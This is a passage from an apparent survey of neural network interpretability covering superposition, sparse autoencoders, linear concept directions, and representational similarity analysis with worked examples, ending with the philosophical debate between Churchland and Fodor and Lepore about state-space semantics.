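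They also call this superposition, but they use the term more narrowly than van Gelder did, only for cases where there are more features than dimensions. Two perpendicular directions that both draw on the same two units are superposed in van Gelder's sense but not in theirs.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, that the number of features a layer can hold also depends on the method used to read them. A single unit can hold two features if one pushes its output up and the other pushes it down. If both are rare enough, a ReLU readout recovers them almost perfectly, while the best linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. In larger layers, a linear readout that must handle every combination of k active features needs a width that grows almost as fast as k², while methods that search for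 the sparsest explanation need a width that grows only about as fast as k. An analyst using such a search might therefore recover concepts that the network's next layer can't read.

### Recovering the directions

Concept activation vectors require someone to name the concept first. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find the directions without names. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

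x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

The list is often 16 to 64 times as long as the layer is wide. In the standard version, training adjusts the directions d and the nonnegative amounts z to reduce the reconstruction error plus a penalty λ(z₁ + … + z_m), which pushes most of the amounts to zero. In early work on small language models, researchers found directions for DNA sequences and legal terms. Researchers later applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

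It is hard to check whether these are the network's own directions, because nobody knows what the true ones are. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made data from known directions. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder on the data. When some directions were much more common than others, as happens with features in real networks, all four types accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active directions per input, recovered 43 per cent.

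The features were crowded together but could still be recovered. When all of them were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of the 3,200 directions, while another type, BatchTopK, came close to only 3. A respectable reconstruction did not show that an autoencoder had found the directions.

Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary autoencoders in real language models with versions whose directions or activation patterns they had fixed at, or kept near, random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for ordinary ones, 0.69 against 0.72 when single directions had to predict known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model, so these tests barely distinguish the two. However, one of the baselines kept near random values could still have learned quite a lot. It let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees,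 which is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to its starting point. Two random directions in a layer as wide as the one they used in Gemma-2-2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

Sparse autoencoders can also mix features together if they are set to allow too few active directions. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found this in toy data with exactly perpendicular features, where the autoencoders mixed features that tended to occur together. Korznikov and colleagues also cite studies from 2025 in which sparse autoencoders did poorly on practical tasks or found different features from different random starts. Shi and colleagues agree that the failures are well documented, but report that the recovered directions are useful for monitoring and editing models in particular settings. That is a reason to keep using the method, but it doesn't show that the network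 itself uses the same set of directions.

### How straight the directions are

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) ask why training should produce consistent directions. Their model has two concepts, shape and colour. Subtracting the average activation vector for red circles from the one for red squares gives a shape direction, and doing the same with the blue shapes gives another. The abstraction score, α, is the cosine of the angle between these two directions. When α = 1, the shape direction is the same for both colours. As α falls, a probe trained on red shapes makes more mistakes on blue ones.

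For a two-layer network without nonlinearities, they derived the value that α reaches at the end of training:

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

Here νₓ measures how strongly shape and colour interact in the inputs, relative to the effect of shape alone, and ν_y measures the same for the target outputs. If both are 0.5, α ends at 0.33. If the targets label shape and colour separately, ν_y is 0 and α ends at 1, no matter how strongly the two interact in the inputs. So in this model, straight directions depend on the task as much as on the data.

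The formula relies on strong assumptions, including symmetrical data and an output layer that is always optimal. α changed less regularly in a deep image network that Yang and colleagues trained on pictures of simple shapes, rising and falling during training before levelling off well below 1. Their extended theory predicts that more depth raises α and that a ReLU lowers it. They found signs of the ReLU effect in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4, where removing nonlinearities helped probes generalise. Concept directions in real networks seem to be approximately straight, and how straight they are depends on the concept, the layer and the training.

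A single direction doesn't suit some concepts, such as the days of the week. The days form a cycle, and a straight line can't put every day next to both of its neighbours. A circle can, but it needs two dimensions. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days follow at equal intervals around the circle, Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, 0.62, and differ only in the second.

As the dot moves across the columns, its coarse code traces a curve in activation space. Moving the dot one column changes which cell is active in one array, moving it two columns changes two arrays, and moving it three or more changes all three. The distance between the old and new activation vectors is 1.41 for one column, 2 for two, and 2.45 for three or more. A weighted sum of the activations still gives the column, which is the average of the centres of the active cells. But moving an activation vector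 in the direction of the weights doesn't produce the pattern for a later column. The medial temporal neurons studied by Cao and colleagues, which responded to objects within particular regions of a feature space, are closer to this scheme than to a single direction per concept.

Elhage and colleagues accept that non-linear representations are possible but expect them to be inefficient, since a network may need several layers to use them. They also say that many non-linear representations can be redescribed as directions for more exotic features. This makes the linear view hard to refute, because someone can always change the list of features. Their toy models don't settle the question either, since every feature in them is a single number.

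### Only a change of axes?

Someone who favours single units could reply that a direction differs from a unit only in the choice of axes. If we rotate the axes until one lies along "animal", the concept has a single coordinate again. Olah partly agrees, and calls a rotated local code distributed only in a trivial sense because the rotation doesn't change the geometry. In his lecture, Hinton also treats "distributed" as a relative term, like "moving", which describes how concepts relate to neurons.

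In some layers, whether a concept is spread over many units depends on the axes the analyst chooses. Elhage and colleagues point out that if we multiply a word embedding by an invertible matrix M and build M⁻¹ into the weights that follow, the network behaves exactly as before, although every unit now has a different output. The same is true of the residual stream, the running vector that carries information between the layers of a large language model.

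But the units' axes do affect what the network computes where a nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. In the rotated animal code, dog was (0.71, −0.71). A relu turns this into (0.71, 0) and leaves cat, car and truck unchanged, so dog's score on the animal direction drops from 1 to 0.5. Whether a concept lies along one of the units' axes is therefore a fact about the network. This fits the rotation test in network dissection, where random axes matched far fewer concepts than the units did.

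No rotation can undo crowding. Three directions in a plane can't each have an axis of their own, whatever the axes are. This is the best reason to think that "distributed" can describe a network itself, but it depends on which concepts we count. An analyst who knew only about A and B in the example above could choose slanted axes that gave each its own coordinate, and would see no crowding. (Whether analysts should be free to choose such axes is a separate dispute.)

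Olah's main point is that the word "distributed" covers two competing strategies, compositional codes and dense codes. In his example of four colours and four shapes, a local code needs 16 units, one for each coloured shape. A compositional code uses eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a red circle turns on two of them. A dense code gives each of the 16 coloured shapes its own pattern over four units. In the compositional code, whatever the network learns about red carries over to every red shape. The dense code uses the fewest units, but a weighted sum of them can't pick out most of the colours or shapes. Hinton and colleagues credited distributed representations with both generalisation and economy, but Olah's examples show that a network has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

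### What people recognise in a direction

If the network doesn't determine which axes to use, an analyst may prefer the ones people can understand. *Local vs Distributed Representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) is the first version of the comparison described in the previous section. In its third experiment, participants saw synthetic images alongside the photographs. They chose correctly 80.0 per cent of the time with directions and 74.1 per cent with units, a gap about the same size as in the first experiment. In all three experiments, the advantage of directions grew in deeper layers. Those layers are closer to the network's decision, so more of what they encode probably concerns whole objects.

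The 2024 version also measured how much ResNet50's score for an image fell when the researchers set the most active direction, or the most active unit, to zero. Removing the direction lowered the score more in all layers except the first block. Part of that difference may arise because removing a direction spread over many units removes more activity than removing one unit. The later measurements, which used small changes and found about equal effects in ResNet50, are a fairer comparison.

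Colin and colleagues call their task "a loose proxy" for interpretability. A participant can see that a tenth picture belongs with the other nine without being able to say what the pictures have in common.

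## How representational similarity analysis works

When the same network is trained twice from different random starting weights, a given unit in one copy usually has no counterpart in the other. The numbering of units is also arbitrary. Reordering the 512 hidden units of the digit-recognition network, along with their weights, would leave every output the same. Brains pose the same difficulty. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) point out in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* that individuals have different numbers of neurons, so their neurons cannot be matched one to one. They compare the fine pattern of activity in a brain region to a fingerprint, which is unique to each individual, and the region itself to a finger, which does the same job in everyone.

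One way to deal with this correspondence problem is to fit a translation, for example by predicting each neuron's output from a weighted sum of a network's units. But with 512 units and 92 images, an analyst has 512 weights to choose for each neuron and only 92 measurements to match. Some choice of weights will normally match them all exactly, even if the network works nothing like the brain. Analysts can penalise large weights and test the predictions on new images, but the result then depends partly on how they do this.

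Representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs no translation, because it compares only distances, which each system supplies for itself.

### An idea from psychology

Representational similarity analysis grew out of a 1970 paper by the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman. They proposed that the relations among internal representations match the relations among the things represented, whereas an older tradition held that each mental state resembles the thing it represents. They called this match a second-order isomorphism. "The internal representation for a square need not itself be square", they wrote, but it should be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon.

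In their experiment, people judged how similar US states are in shape, once from the states' names alone and once with the outlines in view. The two sets of judgments agreed closely. People's memories of the shapes therefore seemed to preserve the relations among the real ones, whatever form those memories took. (Philosophers disagree about whether such a match also fixes what an internal state represents.)

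In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) turned the idea into a general method for neuroscience by proposing to use tables of dissimilarities to connect brain recordings, behaviour and models. Others had already applied similarity analysis to brain scans and computational models. The rows and columns of each table stand for stimuli, so a table from an electrode and a table from a network have the same layout if they cover the same stimuli, even though they come from different kinds of measurement.

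### The procedure

An analysis with n stimuli goes as follows:

1. Choose the stimulus set, for example n photographs.
2. Present every stimulus to both systems and record an activation vector for each one.
3. Within each system, calculate the distance between the activation vectors for every pair of stimuli, and enter the distances in an n-by-n dissimilarity matrix.
4. List the entries above the diagonal of each matrix in the same order, and correlate the two lists.
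5. Shuffle the stimulus labels of one matrix many times, and count how often the shuffled matrix gives a correlation at least as high.
6. Compare the correlation with the noise ceiling, which is the highest value that the noise in the measurements allows.

The entries below the diagonal repeat those above it, and the diagonal is all zeros, so each matrix for n stimuli gives n(n − 1)/2 distances. A hypothesis can replace one of the systems if it predicts how far apart the stimuli should be.

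The analyst has to choose two measures, one for comparing activation vectors in step 3 and one for comparing matrices in step 4. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for methods of this kind, calls them the inner and outer similarity functions. A common inner choice is Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance. For activation vectors a and b in a layer of m units, it is

d(a, b) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a_m − b_m)²)

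The other common choice is correlation distance:

d(a, b) = 1 − r(a, b)

r(a, b) = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

Here ā is the average output of all the units in pattern a, and the sums run over the units. According to a web page of the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, the distance is 0 for perfectly correlated patterns, 1 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for perfectly opposed ones. The patterns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) have a correlation distance of 0, because they rise in the same proportions, but a Euclidean distance of 3.74. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used correlation distance in 2008. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), a critique of similarity analysis in neuroscience, uses Euclidean distance.

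### Three small networks

Suppose three networks, each with a layer of two units, respond to four pictures like this:

| Stimulus | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| dog | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 4, 3 |
| car | 4, 3 | 0.71, 4.95 | 1, 0 |
| truck | 4, 4 | 0, 5.66 | 4, 4 |

Network B is network A rotated by 45 degrees. No unit in B matches a unit in A. For example, B's first unit gives cat and truck the same output, and neither of A's units does that. Network C uses the same four points as A but swaps the positions of dog and car.

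Each network has six distances between pairs:

| Pair | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| cat, car | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| cat, truck | 5.66 | 5.66 | 5.66 |
| dog, car | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| dog, truck | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| car, truck | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The lists for A and B are identical, so their correlation is 1. The correlation between A and C is about −0.45. Pairs that are close in A, such as cat and dog, are far apart in C, and two of the pairs that are far apart in A are close in C. The swap leaves the other two distances unchanged, which keeps the correlation from being lower.

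An analyst could also test the hypothesis that the layer separates animals from vehicles and makes no finer distinctions. Under that hypothesis, the distance would be 0 within each group and, say, 1 between the groups. These predicted distances correlate with A's distances at 0.98 and with C's at −0.50.

### Monkeys and people

Kriegeskorte and colleagues used the method to compare monkeys and humans. They showed the same 92 images of isolated objects to two monkeys and four people, and measured activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. They used electrodes to record 674 single neurons in the monkeys. For the people, they used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, and selected the 316 voxels in this region that had responded most strongly to pictures in separate scans. Each voxel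 was about two millimetres wide and contained many neurons, so the researchers could not have matched individual voxels to individual monkey neurons.

The 92 images gave 4,186 distances for each species, and the two lists correlated at 0.49. In both species, animate and inanimate objects tended to be far apart, and faces were especially close together.

To check whether the split between animate and inanimate objects produced the whole correlation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues repeated the analysis within each group. The correlation was 0.51 among the animate objects and 0.20 among the inanimate ones, so the species' representations also matched to some extent on finer distinctions. They found no detectable agreement among the 12 human faces, where the correlation was −0.05, but 12 faces give only 66 pairs, which is a small number for such a test.

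Objects in the same category often look alike, so the match might also have come from simple visual properties. The researchers tested several simple descriptions of the images, including silhouettes, colour histograms and low-resolution copies, and none of them produced the same categories. They also ranked all the distances within each region from smallest to largest. In the human inferior temporal cortex, pairs of one animate and one inanimate object ranked on average 36 percentile points higher than pairs from the same group. In the early visual cortex, the difference was only about 5 points. Distances in the two human regions correlated at 0.38, so appearance still had some influence.

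### Which changes leave the matrix alone

*Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) divides methods for comparing networks into two families. The first finds the best alignment between two sets of activation vectors, such as a rotation, and then measures the remaining difference. The second, which includes RSA, compares summaries that such alignments would not change. Rotating the activation space, reflecting it, or adding the same vector to every point leaves all the Euclidean distances unchanged. Reordering the units is one of these transformations, so RSA avoids the correspondence problem.

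Comparing two representations by their matrices of pairwise similarities is closely related to aligning their points directly. The Bures distance between two similarity matrices equals the distance that remains after rotating one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible. An analyst who compares the matrices instead of fitting a rotation is therefore still assuming that rotations don't matter.

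The correlation in step 4 is also unaffected by some other differences between the networks. If every activation in network A doubled, all its distances would double too, but their correlation with B's distances would still be 1. Adding a constant to every distance wouldn't change the correlation either.

Stretching some axes more than others does change the result. In the two-unit code A from the first section, cat was (1, 1), dog (1, 0), car (0, 1) and truck (0, 0), so cat was at distance 1 from both dog and car. Multiplying the second unit's output by 3 moves cat to distance 3 from dog but leaves it at distance 1 from car. The correlation between the old and new distances is only 0.56. But if the next layer divides its weights for that unit by 3, the network behaves exactly as before. Two networks can therefore compute the same thing in nearly the same way and still have rather different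 matrices.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, notes that the inner measure determines which changes go unnoticed. With correlation distance, scaling a single activation vector up or down makes no difference, but a reflection can. The patterns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are at correlation distance 1.5. If the second unit's sign flips, the second pattern becomes (0, −1, 0) and the distance falls to 0.5, while the Euclidean distance remains 1.41. A rotation, too, can change correlation distances, because they depend on the average output across units. The perfect match between networks A and B thus depends on using Euclidean distance. (Correlation distance would be useless for them anyway, since two patterns over only two units always have a correlation of 1 or −1, if they have one at all.)

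### Centered kernel alignment

Researchers in machine learning often use a close relative of RSA called centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing networks in 2019. It starts from similarities instead of distances. In the linear version, the analyst subtracts the average activation vector from every activation vector, so that the points are centred on the origin. The similarity of stimuli i and j is then the dot product of their centred vectors:

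Kᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x̄) · (xⱼ − x̄)

To compare two systems with similarity matrices K and L, the analyst calculates

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over every entry, including the diagonal. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) gives the same formula in matrix notation and does the centring by multiplying by a matrix with entries δᵢⱼ − 1/n, where δᵢⱼ is 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.

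The similarities contain the same information as the Euclidean distances, since

dᵢⱼ² = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

In network A, the similarity of cat with itself is 8.125, of dog with itself 4.625, and of cat with dog 5.875. The formula gives the squared distance between cat and dog as 8.125 + 4.625 − 2 × 5.875 = 1.

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) explains that the methods differ mainly in how they compare the matrices. RSA usually correlates the entries above the diagonal, often after converting them to ranks, whereas CKA measures the angle between the whole matrices. The scores can differ greatly as a result. Networks A and B have a CKA of 1, as expected, but networks A and C have a CKA of 0.08, even though their distances correlate at −0.45. Linear CKA can't be negative, so a reversed arrangement gets a score of zero or close to it. A score of 0.3 therefore doesn't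 mean the same thing in RSA as in CKA.

### From distances to readouts

The distances limit what later stages of a network can easily tell apart. Suppose each unit in network A has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible readout could then distinguish cat from dog, which are at distance 1, about 69 per cent of the time, and cat from car, at distance 5, about 99 per cent of the time.

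Most artificial networks have no such noise, so a readout can separate any two points that differ at all, but it needs larger weights for closer points. To make a weighted sum differ by 1 between two stimuli at distance d, the weight vector must have a length of at least 1/d. This minimum is 1 for cat and dog and 0.2 for cat and car.

The full matrix also determines which groups of stimuli a weighted sum could separate. In network A, a weighted sum could separate the animals from the vehicles, with a gap of 4.24 between the two groups. It could also separate dog and car from cat and truck, because the first unit minus the second is 1 for dog and car and 0 for the others, but the gap between these pairs is only 0.71, a sixth as wide. No weighted sum can separate cat and car from dog and truck, because the line from cat to car crosses the line from dog to truck. The same is true of network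 B, with different weights.

This illustrates the argument in *Representational models* (Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, 2017) that the geometry determines how well any feature can be decoded. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt et al., 2023) contrasts this with training a single linear decoder, which shows the geometry along only one direction. A probe for animals would reveal the 4.24 gap in network A but not the 0.71 gap.

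These guarantees apply to the matrix itself, and a high correlation between two matrices is weaker evidence than an exact match. If dog moved to cat's position in network A, no readout could distinguish them, but the new distances would still correlate with the old ones at 0.98 because the large gap between animals and vehicles dominates the correlation. Even an exact match shows only what a later stage could read.

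### Measuring distances through noise

An artificial network usually gives the same activation vector each time it sees the same picture. Brain recordings don't, and the noise makes patterns look further apart than they are. Suppose two stimuli produce exactly the same true pattern in 100 voxels, and each measurement contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected squared distance between the measured patterns is

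2 × 100 × 0.1² = 2

Noise makes the measured distance around 1.4 when the true distance is 0. If the noise is the same for every stimulus, it adds the same amount to every squared distance on average, so their order doesn't change. But some stimuli may produce noisier responses than others, and measurements that are close together in time may share some of their noise. One pair of stimuli can then seem further apart than another pair when they are really closer together.

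Cross-validation removes this bias. The experimenter measures every pattern at least twice, in separate runs, and calculates the difference between two stimuli in each run. Multiplying the two differences together, unit by unit, and adding up the results gives

d² = (a₁ − b₁) · (a₂ − b₂)

where the subscripts now refer to the runs. A true difference appears in both runs and contributes to the total. Independent noise is as likely to have opposite signs in the two runs as the same sign, so on average it cancels out. For two identical stimuli, run 1 might give a difference of (0.3, −0.2) and run 2 a difference of (−0.1, 0.2). The ordinary squared distances are 0.13 and 0.05, while the cross-validated estimate is −0.07. No real distance is negative, but the analyst should keep such values. Replacing them with zeros would bring the bias back.

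Voxels also differ in how noisy they are, and neighbouring voxels tend to share noise. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account by measuring differences relative to the noise:

d² = (a − b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − b)

Here Σ is a matrix containing the variance of the noise in each voxel and its covariance between voxels. If two voxels have independent noise and one's noise has twice the standard deviation of the other's, a difference of 2 in the noisier voxel counts the same as a difference of 1 in the quieter one. The distances then better reflect how well a readout could tell the response patterns apart. Analysts often combine the two corrections by cross-validating the Mahalanobis distance, which gives the "crossnobis" distance. For single neurons, whose responses usually vary more when they fire faster, analysts can take the square root of the firing rates before computing distances.

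Correlation distance can be badly misleading when data are noisy. If a region responds to neither of two stimuli, the recorded patterns are pure noise, so their correlation is near 0 and their correlation distance is about 1, even though no readout could distinguish the stimuli.

### Testing the match

The distances in a matrix are not independent. In the comparison of monkeys and people, each image appears in 91 of the 4,186 distances, so an error in its activation vector affects all 91. A standard correlation test would treat the 4,186 distances as separate pieces of evidence and make chance matches look significant.

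Shuffling the stimulus labels avoids this problem. The analyst reorders the rows and columns of one matrix together, which keeps its internal structure but breaks its connection with the other matrix. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did this 10,000 times and estimated that the probability of getting a correlation of 0.49 or higher by chance was less than 1 in 10,000.

With too few stimuli, the test can't reach significance even when the match is perfect. Four stimuli have only 24 possible orders, and two of these give a perfect correlation between networks A and B. One is the correct order, and the other swaps cat with truck and dog with car, which happens to leave all six distances unchanged. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 2/24, or 0.083, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

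Shuffling tests whether two matrices are related for the stimuli in the experiment. To test whether the result would hold for other stimuli or other people, an analyst can use bootstrapping, which repeats the analysis many times on random resamples of the stimuli or people. Resampling both at once in the obvious way counts the measurement noise roughly three times, which makes the result look more uncertain than it is, but newer software corrects for this. If a model has adjustable parameters, such as a weight for each feature, the analyst has to fit them on some of the data and test the model on the rest.

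The choice of outer measure also matters. A hypothesis like "animals against vehicles" predicts only that some distances are larger than others, so comparing ranks makes more sense than comparing exact values. But it also predicts many ties, and Spearman's correlation, the usual rank measure, favours models that predict ties. A variant called ρₐ removes this advantage by averaging over all the ways of breaking ties. Models that predict exact distances allow a more sensitive comparison that corrects for the dependence among distances that share a stimulus. For squared distances with equal, independent noise, cosine similarity with this correction equals linear CKA.

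Even a highly significant correlation can be low, possibly because of noise. Kriegeskorte (2015), in *Introduction to representational similarity analysis*, describes the noise ceiling as the highest accuracy any model could achieve, and estimates it by using other people's data as the model. The analyst correlates each person's matrix with the average matrix of everyone else, then averages the results. This estimate is somewhat too low, because the average of the others is noisy too. Including each person in the average gives an estimate that is somewhat too high, so the ceiling should lie between the two. A model that correlates with the brain at 0.3 has little room for improvement if the ceiling is 0.35, but a lot if it is 0.8.

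Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) released Matlab software for RSA in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*. A more recent Python toolbox adds the cross-validated distances, the corrected bootstrap and a test of whether a model falls significantly below the lower estimate of the noise ceiling. In a simulation, its developers generated artificial brain data from the second convolutional layer of AlexNet and compared the data with every layer of the network. The analysis correctly identified that layer as the source, and the layer's score was not significantly below the ceiling.

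### A region but no unit

That simulation located a representation in a layer, and RSA can also locate one in a brain region. In a "searchlight" analysis, researchers move a small volume through a brain scan and compare the matrix at each position with a hypothesis. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also changed which voxels they included in their region. The categories were already visible with 100 voxels and faded only when the researchers included thousands. The categories remained after the researchers removed two areas known for responding to faces and places, so those areas alone can't have produced them.

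Within the chosen region, however, the matrix doesn't show which units carry a distinction. The squared distance between cat and car is 25 in both networks, but the first and second units contribute 16 and 9 in network A, and 0.5 and 24.5 in network B. Because the matrix contains only the total, an analyst could use it to recover the arrangement of the four points but not their angle relative to the units' axes, and so could not say which weighted sum of units separates animals from vehicles.

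To study one unit, an analyst could compute a matrix from that unit alone, or leave it out and see how the matrix changes. But the analyst is then choosing which units to examine again, and the result depends on the network's axes, as it did for the rotated animal code.

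## The view that similarity structure reveals what is represented

A dissimilarity matrix doesn't show which units carry a distinction. On one view of concepts, this omission doesn't matter, because a state's position relative to the network's other states is what makes it represent dogs, and the matrix records that position. A weaker view is that the matrix is evidence of what a state represents, whatever gives the state its content, just as tree rings are evidence of a tree's age without causing it.

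Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) are closer to the weaker view. They say that calling neural activity a representation implies that later neurons use its information in a way that contributes to behaviour, and a table of distances can't show that. The philosopher Paul Churchland took the stronger view, and most of the philosophical debate has been about his version.

### Churchland's state space

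Churchland (2009), in *Neurosemantics*, describes the general problem as mapping one person's concepts onto another's while preserving their meaning. His early answer relied on the axes of activation space. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, says that Churchland's early examples treated each unit as measuring one property, such as the amount of light in some range of wavelengths. Two patterns had the same content if they lay at the same point in that space.

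One of his examples was a face-recognition network that Cottrell helped develop. It took photographs of 64 by 64 pixels and reported whether each showed a face, whether the face was male or female, and which of 11 people it belonged to. With photographs of new people and scenes, it always distinguished faces from other things and got the sex right about 80 per cent of the time. Its hidden layer had one region for faces, divided into a male part and a female part. Typical faces lay near the middle of each part, and ambiguous ones lay near the boundary.

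Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that Churchland had only moved the problem of semantic identity, not solved it. If concepts are similar when they have similar positions in the same space, we need to know when two people have the same space. Presumably the dimensions of their spaces must mean the same thing, which is "just the old semantic identity problem back again". No two brains have the same neurons and connections. If content depends on those, two people never share a concept, and it is hard to explain how they communicate.

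In 1998 Churchland stopped defining a point's content by its position along the axes of a network's state space. In a passage quoted in Shea's *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), he wrote that a point's content depends on its position relative to the other contentful points and on its causal relations to stable features of the environment. He pictured the centres of a network's categories as the corners of a solid. Two networks that sort faces into the same four families might contain solids of the same shape, with one rotated relative to the other.

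Churchland suggested scoring the match between two solids by comparing each edge d in one with the corresponding edge d′ in the other:

similarity = 1 − average of |d − d′| / (d + d′)

The obvious weakness of this measure is that it barely distinguishes networks with different similarity structures from networks that differ only in size. Networks A and C from the previous section, in which dog and car had swapped places, score 0.56, while network A and a copy of it at twice the size score only 0.67. Correlating the distances gives −0.45 for the swapped pair and 1 for the enlarged copy. Townsend also compared the two measures on simple arrangements of points and preferred the correlation.

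### Colour networks with different inputs

Laakso and Cottrell proposed comparing two networks by correlating the distances between points in one with the corresponding distances in the other, first in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998) and then in a fuller version in 2000. Their method is essentially RSA, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed as a general method for neuroscience in 2008. Laakso and Cottrell argued that points in two networks represent the same thing if they have the same distances to the other points, whatever the axes of the two spaces mean.

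Laakso and Cottrell tested the idea on 627 colour samples, each described by how strongly it reflected light at different wavelengths. The networks had to sort the samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The researchers encoded the samples in four ways and likened the resulting networks to species with different sense organs.

| Encoding | What the network receives | Input units |
|---|---|---|
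| Real | 12 readings, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1 | 12 |
| Binary | Each reading as an eight-digit binary number | 96 |
| Gaussian | Each reading as a bump of activity over five units | 60 |
| Sequential | The sample's serial number, from 001 to 627, with one unit per digit | 3 |

(Shea's example of the number 211, in an earlier section, comes from the binary version.)

In the first experiment, they trained five networks on each encoding, each with three hidden units. The hidden-layer distances of networks with the same encoding always correlated above 0.87. Correlations between networks trained on the real, binary and Gaussian encodings were all above 0.8, and correlations with the sequential networks were somewhat lower.

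The second experiment used the sequential encoding and a version of the real one with 61 readings, and varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, the average correlation between networks of different sizes with the same encoding was 0.934 for both encodings. Their correlations with the input patterns averaged only 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one, so the networks had not just copied the arrangement of their inputs. This is a good answer to the question of how networks with different numbers of units can be in comparable states.

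The evidence about different senses is weaker. The real and Gaussian inputs correlated at nearly 1 before training, and the binary inputs correlated with both at about 0.6. Only the sequential encoding differed greatly from the others, and it revealed part of the answer because the samples were ordered by colour, with the first 115 red and the next 120 yellow.

In the second experiment, networks trained on light readings correlated at only about 0.3 with networks trained on serial numbers, although both had learned to name the same five colours. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the most likely reason. They may be right, but this comparison is also the closest to the case that worried Fodor and Lepore, in which two systems use the same words but have little else in common.

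### Agreement about groups

Townsend repeated the experiments from the 2000 paper, with similar results, and then applied the method to faces. He trained 105 networks, with between 5 and 25 hidden units, to name ten people from 80 photographs. The distances between all pairs of photographs had an average correlation of 0.83 across networks. He then averaged the activation vectors for each person, which gives the corners of Churchland's solid, and found that the distances between those averages had a correlation of 0.07 across networks.

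The networks grouped the photographs in the same way but differed almost completely in which people they represented as similar. The overall correlation between their distances could still be high. Of the 3,160 pairs of photographs, 280 show the same person twice. Suppose the distance is 0 for those pairs and averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.13, for the others. Even if the variation among the others is unrelated in two networks, their distances will correlate at 0.84.

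About a fifth of the pairs in the colour task share a colour, so the same assumptions would give a correlation of 0.92. Grouping alone could therefore account for most of Laakso and Cottrell's 0.934. It probably isn't the only cause, because Townsend found that colour networks consistently developed arrangements that matched human colour judgments. Network size also mattered for faces. In networks with 80 hidden units, the distances between the ten people's averages correlated at 0.81.

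### What the challenge still asks

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that Churchland had answered a different question. A neural space has one dimension for each neuron, while a semantic space has one for each property that a concept's owner associates with things, such as hardness or weight. Laakso and Cottrell's method might show that creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, which Fodor and Lepore compared to explaining how a vacuum tube and a transistor can both be amplifiers. They held that drawing conclusions about meaning would require a further argument that matching brain states have matching contents.

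They illustrate the gap with the concept of a rock. In their example, one person thinks about things only as hard or soft, black or white, and heavy or light. A second person uses the same three dimensions and gives rocks the same place on each, but also thinks about how alive things are, and believes that rocks are more alive than turtles. The first person's space is contained in the second's, yet it seems wrong to conclude that the two people have the same concept of a rock.

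Less exotic cases are common. For example, one person may know how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara, while another has never heard of Guadalajara. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* discusses this difficulty, which Fodor and Lepore call the collateral information problem. A correlation measures how well two arrangements fit overall, but it doesn't distinguish differences in belief that make for different concepts from those that are just different opinions about the same thing. The result also depends on which stimuli the experimenter chooses. If the stimuli were all stones, the two people in the rock example might match perfectly, but adding a few turtles could lower the correlation.

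Another of their objections concerns the causal half of Churchland's account. If a redness dimension has its content because red things cause activity along it, then the concept "dog" could have its content because dogs cause it, and its distance from "cat" would not help determine what it means. Churchland needs a reason to let causes determine the content of some states and geometry the content of others.

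Laakso and Cottrell's own procedure makes this objection harder to answer. They paired a point in one network with a point in another because the same colour sample had produced both, and they calculated the correlation only after pairing the points. A high correlation then shows that the two networks relate red to the other colours in the same way, but the procedure assumes that red in one network corresponds to red in the other.

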